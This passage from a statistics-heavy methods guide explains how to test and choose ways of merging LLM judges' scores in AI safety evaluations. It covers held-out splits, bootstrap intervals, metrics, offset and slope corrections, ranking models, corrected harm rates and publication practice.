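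A random split puts responses from the same attack, AI system and harm category in both the training and test sets, which makes the test too easy. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits of 18 datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Across four language models, the gap between the two methods was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, partly because the classifiers had learned to recognise the datasets. A merging rule with 15 parameters has less capacity to learn such shortcuts, so its gap may well be smaller.

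A random split is still the right test if the calibration set covers everything the panel will grade, in the same proportions. (The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that no single way of splitting suits every purpose.) Safety evaluations regularly meet new attacks and new systems, so they need a harder test:

1. Remove all responses from one attack type and fit every method to the remaining labels.
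2. Merge the judges' scores for the removed responses and compare the results with the human labels.
3. Do the same for every other attack type, then for each responding model and each harm category.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with about ten labelled responses from the removed group returned to the fitting data, and test on the rest of that group.

Estimating a category effect requires at least a few labels from that category, so only step 4 can show how much these effects help. If several attacks use the same requests, keeping each request on one side of the split is also safer.

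The team should compare at least six methods:

| Method | What the fitting labels determine |
|---|---|
| Raw average | Nothing |
| Offset-corrected average | One constant for the panel |
| Median | One constant for the panel |
| Best single judge | Which judge to use, and its offset and slope |
| Bayesian estimator | Offset, slope and noise for each judge |
| Bayesian estimator with category effects | The same for each category, with partial pooling |

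For yes/no decisions, every method should also get a harm threshold fitted to the same labels. The simple average did not have such a threshold in the toxicity experiments with CARE and the Ising model.

If the team uses these results to choose a method, the winner's score will be slightly too good. A final set of labels that the team doesn't use until it has chosen gives a fairer score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government AI bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests keeping 20% to 30% of items for the final evaluation and adds that the absolute number matters more than the percentage. The guide doesn't cover safeguard testing, but this advice applies there too.

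### Bootstrapping the paired differences

All the methods grade the same responses, so the team should compare them response by response. Suppose that on 200 held-out responses, the average has a mean squared error of 0.50 and the estimator has one of 0.40. Each method's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.7, and the two sets have a correlation of 0.9 because both methods tend to make large errors on the same responses. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.10 is 0.06 to 0.14. If the team treated the two sets of errors as unrelated, it would get an interval of −0.04 to 0.24 and wrongly conclude that it couldn't tell which method was more accurate.

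A bootstrap gives such intervals without a formula. It draws a new sample of the same size from the test responses, with replacement, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the recalculated differences. If the data include several responses to each request, the bootstrap should draw requests and include all the responses to each one, because responses to the same request tend to be similar in difficulty.

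*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew 82 papers with replacement and also drew new values for the judge's error rates, which they had estimated from only 164 labelled pairs. A team testing ways to combine judges' scores can do the equivalent by resampling the labels used for fitting and refitting every method in each round.

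The bootstrap can't make up for a small number of groups. If the data include only five attack types, the interval applies to new responses to those five attacks and provides little evidence about a sixth. The team should also report the difference for each held-out attack separately.

### A metric for each use

**Squared error** suits scores that people will read as amounts. Random errors in the human labels add the same amount to every method's squared error on average, so they cancel when one method's error is subtracted from another's. Most responses in a typical evaluation are mild, so a low overall error can hide poor scores for severe ones. The error on responses that people labelled as harmful should therefore be reported separately.

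**Missed harms at a fixed false-alarm rate** suit release decisions. The team sets each method's threshold to flag, say, 5% of the harmless fitting responses, then counts the harmful test responses that score below that threshold. Without a fixed rate, a method could appear to catch more harm simply by flagging more responses. The team also needs to report the false-alarm rate on the test responses, because a threshold set using 100 harmless responses could easily flag anywhere from 2% to 10% of similar new ones.

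Subtracting a constant doesn't change this metric, because the fitted threshold moves by the same amount. A team that can fit its own threshold therefore doesn't need offset correction for yes/no decisions, unless offsets vary by category or some grades are missing.

Rank agreement works well for comparing many AI systems but is coarse when there are few. With six systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.943.

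**Interval coverage** tests the stated uncertainty. On 200 independent responses, a correct 90% interval should contain the true score 86% to 94% of the time. When the team checks intervals against human labels, the intervals must also allow for errors in those labels. If the estimator's standard deviation is 0.71 and the labels have an error variance of 1, even a correct 90% interval for the true score would contain only 66% of the labels. Very wide intervals always have high coverage, so the team should also compare widths. The average needs an interval for this test too, which the team can calculate from the spread of its errors on the fitting labels.

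The team should choose its main metric before seeing any results. Six methods and four metrics give 24 figures, and one of them is likely to favour the estimator by luck.

### Unequal costs

A missed harm usually costs more than a false alarm, which lowers the probability at which it makes sense to flag a response. If nobody can review the response, flagging has the lower expected cost when

probability of harm > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

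With the earlier penalties of 10 for a false alarm and 50 for a miss, the limit is 10/60, or 17%. If the penalties were swapped, it would be 83%.

For judges D, E and F, with a harm threshold of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, the probability of harm reaches 17% when the estimate is 4.8. If all three judges are noisier on a response and the standard deviation is 1.31, the probability reaches 17% at an estimate of 4.2. When two responses have the same estimate, the estimator can therefore flag the one with the less certain estimate more readily. A simple average with one fixed threshold can't do this, and this ability may be the estimator's main advantage for release decisions if its stated uncertainty is accurate.

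### When offsets cancel between two systems

Suppose a panel grades two AI systems and has the same offset and slope for both. Subtracting one system's mean score from the other's cancels the offset and leaves the true difference times the slope. The raw average then shows correctly which system is more harmful, even if both scores are too high.

Correcting for the panel's average false-alarm rate can widen a spurious gap between two systems if the panel wrongly flags one system's style more often than the other's. Suppose 5% of each system's responses are harmful and the panel catches 80% of them. It also flags 2% of system A's harmless responses but 6% of system B's, because B's refusals repeat the dangerous request. The panel then flags 5.9% of A's responses and 9.7% of B's. Correcting both with the average false-alarm rate of 4% gives estimated harm rates of 2.5% for A and 7.5% for B.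 The correction has widened the gap from 3.8 to 5.0 percentage points, although the systems are equally safe.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) measured how much style can affect LLM judges' safety comparisons. The researchers had 11 judges choose the safer response in 2,303 pairs, then added an apologetic opening to every response from one of the two models. This raised that model's win rate by 10 to 15 points with five judges and lowered it by 8 points with Command R. The mean shift across the 11 judges was about 6 points, so averaging would cancel only part of the effect. Juries of several models were more robust than single judges, but even the best juries remained sensitive to such changes. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less easily misled.

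*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared correction can fail. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked exam answers written by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a slope of only 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 |
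|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Shared correction | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

The shared correction subtracts the same offset from both models' scores and divides by the same slope, so it can enlarge the difference between them but cannot reverse it as long as the slope is positive. In biology, dividing the raw difference of −12.7 points by Qwen's slope of 0.38 gives −33, which matches the reported result. The prediction-powered method did better because it used human labels for each model separately, although it exaggerated Gemma 3's lead in biology.

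On the maths tasks, the 95% intervals for the difference in slope included zero for both judges, so a shared correction looked acceptable. But that correction gave the wrong model a clear lead, which shows that relying on this quick check can mislead. These tasks measure correctness rather than harm, but the arithmetic is the same.

A team comparing two systems should therefore label responses from both and estimate the offset and slope separately for each. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 2% and 6% would require about 370 labeled harmless responses from each system.

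### Ranking many systems

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines when judges' scores alone are enough to rank AI systems. With yes/no scores, a judge that is better than chance and has the same error rates for every system ranks them correctly, because the share it flags rises with the share that should be flagged. With three or more score levels, the ranking can be wrong even if the judge's error rates are the same for every system.

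Suppose the levels are 0 for harmless, 1 for mild and 2 for severe. Half of system A's responses are harmless and half are severe, so its true mean is 1.0. System B's responses are 10% harmless and 90% mild, so its true mean is 0.9. A judge that scores harmless responses 0, mild ones 1.5 on average and severe ones 2 gives A a mean of 1.0 and B a mean of 1.35, which reverses the ranking. The offset-and-slope model rules out this kind of judge because it assumes that a judge's average score is a straight-line function of the true level.

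Vossler and colleagues represent their uncertainty about the judges with two Bayesian priors. One describes how much a judge's behaviour may differ between the systems, and the other how well judges distinguish the score levels. Evaluators can vary these priors and check whether the ranking changes. When the researchers allowed much larger differences in how judges treat the systems, the new rankings still correlated above 0.95 with the original ones on three of five benchmarks, but the correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH and 0.77 on MMLU Pro.

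They then averaged over the plausible settings and compared the result with the simple average. The coverage columns show how often a 95% interval contained a system's true rank. The simple average's intervals come from a bootstrap, which accounts for the limited number of questions but not for the judges' errors.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, Bayesian | Rank correlation, average | Coverage, Bayesian | Coverage, average with bootstrap |
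|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.916 | 0.922 | 89% | 56% |
| MMLU Pro | 0.940 | 0.884 | 100% | 47% |
| Omni-MATH | 0.791 | 0.767 | 74% | 37% |
| SummEval | 0.888 | 0.885 | 92% | 73% |
| MT-Bench | 1.000 | 0.943 | 100% | 100% |

The Bayesian method barely changed the rankings, except on MMLU Pro, but its intervals were much better calibrated. On GPQA they were also much wider, as they should be if the judges are unreliable. Even so, their 74% coverage on Omni-MATH is well short of 95%.

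Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, model differences between judges instead. When judge k compares systems i and j, the probability that it prefers i is

1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where s is a system's quality and γₖ is the judge's discrimination. If one system is better by 1, a judge with γ = 2 prefers it 88% of the time, while a judge with γ = 0.2 does so only 55% of the time. The method estimates all the values from the judges' choices, without human labels.

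In simulations, this model's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals from the usual model, which treats all judges alike, contained it too rarely, and even less often as the number of comparisons grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. The simulated judges followed the new model exactly, so the results show what happens if real judges differ in the way it assumes, but not whether they do differ that way.

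On 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, the unweighted ranking already had a very high correlation with the human ranking, 0.9699, and the judge-aware ranking improved it to 0.9955. The judge-aware ranking also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but by a margin of only 0.003, which is small compared with the width of GPT-4's interval (0.515 to 0.941).

Xu and colleagues also report that the judge-aware model's intervals are 5.4% narrower on average than the unweighted model's on this dataset. The comparison is misleading because the two models put their scores on different scales. The judge-aware scores span 1.31 and the unweighted ones 1.93, so the judge-aware intervals are about 40% wider relative to the span of each model's scores. The judge-aware model also gives each judge one discrimination value for all systems, so it can't correct a judge that favours one system's style.

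### Correcting a reported rate

Many evaluations report only the share of responses that a judge or panel flags. Jain and colleagues corrected such shares with the offset-and-slope model, and for a single yes/no judge the correction is a short formula. If π is the true share of harmful responses, sensitivity is the catch rate and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate, then

π = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

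This is the flagged share minus the offset, divided by the slope. For a panel, the team can treat the merged verdict as a single judge and measure its two rates directly, without assuming anything about how the judges' errors are correlated.

Suppose a panel flags 30% of responses and has a sensitivity of 0.9. The answer depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
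| 0.85 | 20% |
| 0.80 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 8% |
| 0.70 | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.70, false alarms on harmless responses would account for all the flags. A corrected rate of 14% therefore means little without an interval. The approximate variance in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + π² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the flagged share of n responses, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ harmless labelled responses, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful ones. With n = 1,000, a specificity of 0.80 and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval runs from 4% to 25%. About 84% of the variance comes from the uncertain specificity, so extra labels should go mostly to harmless responses. Changing the split to 150 harmless and 50 harmful narrows the interval to between 5% and 23%.

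In tests on Chatbot Arena with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, 95% intervals of this type contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges tested there would have given a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

The correction stays valid if the share of harmful responses changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the flagged share by the judge's precision. In the example with a specificity of 0.80, this gives 12.9% instead of 14.3%, because it removes the false alarms without adding the harmful responses the judge missed. Precision also changes with the share of harmful responses, so the team would have to measure it again for each attack and system.

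Even when a judge flags very few responses, many could be harmful if it misses most harmful ones. If a judge flags none of 300 responses, the share it would flag overall is probably below 1%. If it catches 20% of harmful responses, up to 5% of all responses could still be harmful, and if it catches only 2%, up to half could be. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, concludes that a rate of zero can't put any limit on the true rate without independent human data.

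### Choosing between the methods

The simplest method that passes the test should win, since every extra parameter is something that can go out of date. A reasonable order of decisions is:

1. If the panel's scores barely separate harmful from harmless responses in some group, have people grade that group. No merging rule will rescue it.
2. Keep the raw average if its only job is to rank systems and the panel's offset and slope are similar for all of them, or if its error is already small enough for the decision at hand.
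3. Subtract a constant if people will use the scores or rates as amounts, the panel's offset is above the break-even size for the number of labels, and the correction reduces error in most held-out groups.
4. Use the full estimator if it beats the offset-corrected average by a margin chosen in advance, the paired interval excludes zero, and no important harm category gets clearly worse. Add category effects only if they bring a further gain in step 4 of the held-out test.
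5. If the best single judge beats all the merged scores on held-out groups, use that judge.

A team with few labels can check the agreement dispersion first, since a low value suggests that weighting the judges would improve little on the average. A team that needs probabilities, for example to decide which responses people should review, may prefer the estimator even if its squared error is no lower than the average's. Its intervals must then pass the coverage test, which they will probably fail if the formula doesn't account for a low effective number of judges.

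### What to publish

Other researchers can check or redo the merge if the team publishes:

- every judge's raw score for every response, including failed and missing grades
- the human labels in the calibration set, how the team chose those responses, and which ones it used for fitting and for testing
- each judge's offset, slope and noise variance, with intervals, and the prior
- the judges' exact versions, prompts and settings, and the merging code
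- the simple average next to the estimator's result, with the paired difference and its interval.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends keeping the judges' full logs. If the responses contain dangerous instructions, the team can withhold the text and still release the scores and labels with an identifier, attack type and harm category for each response. Fiedler recommends saying whether the systems being compared shared a calibration set and reporting the difference in the judge's slope between them. Intervals also need a note on which sources of uncertainty they include, because an interval that accounts only for the sampling of test responses can be far too narrow.

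Publishing the simple average keeps the result comparable with earlier evaluations that used the same judges and responses. If the average and the estimator give different results for which system is safer, readers can use the raw scores to find the judges and categories responsible.
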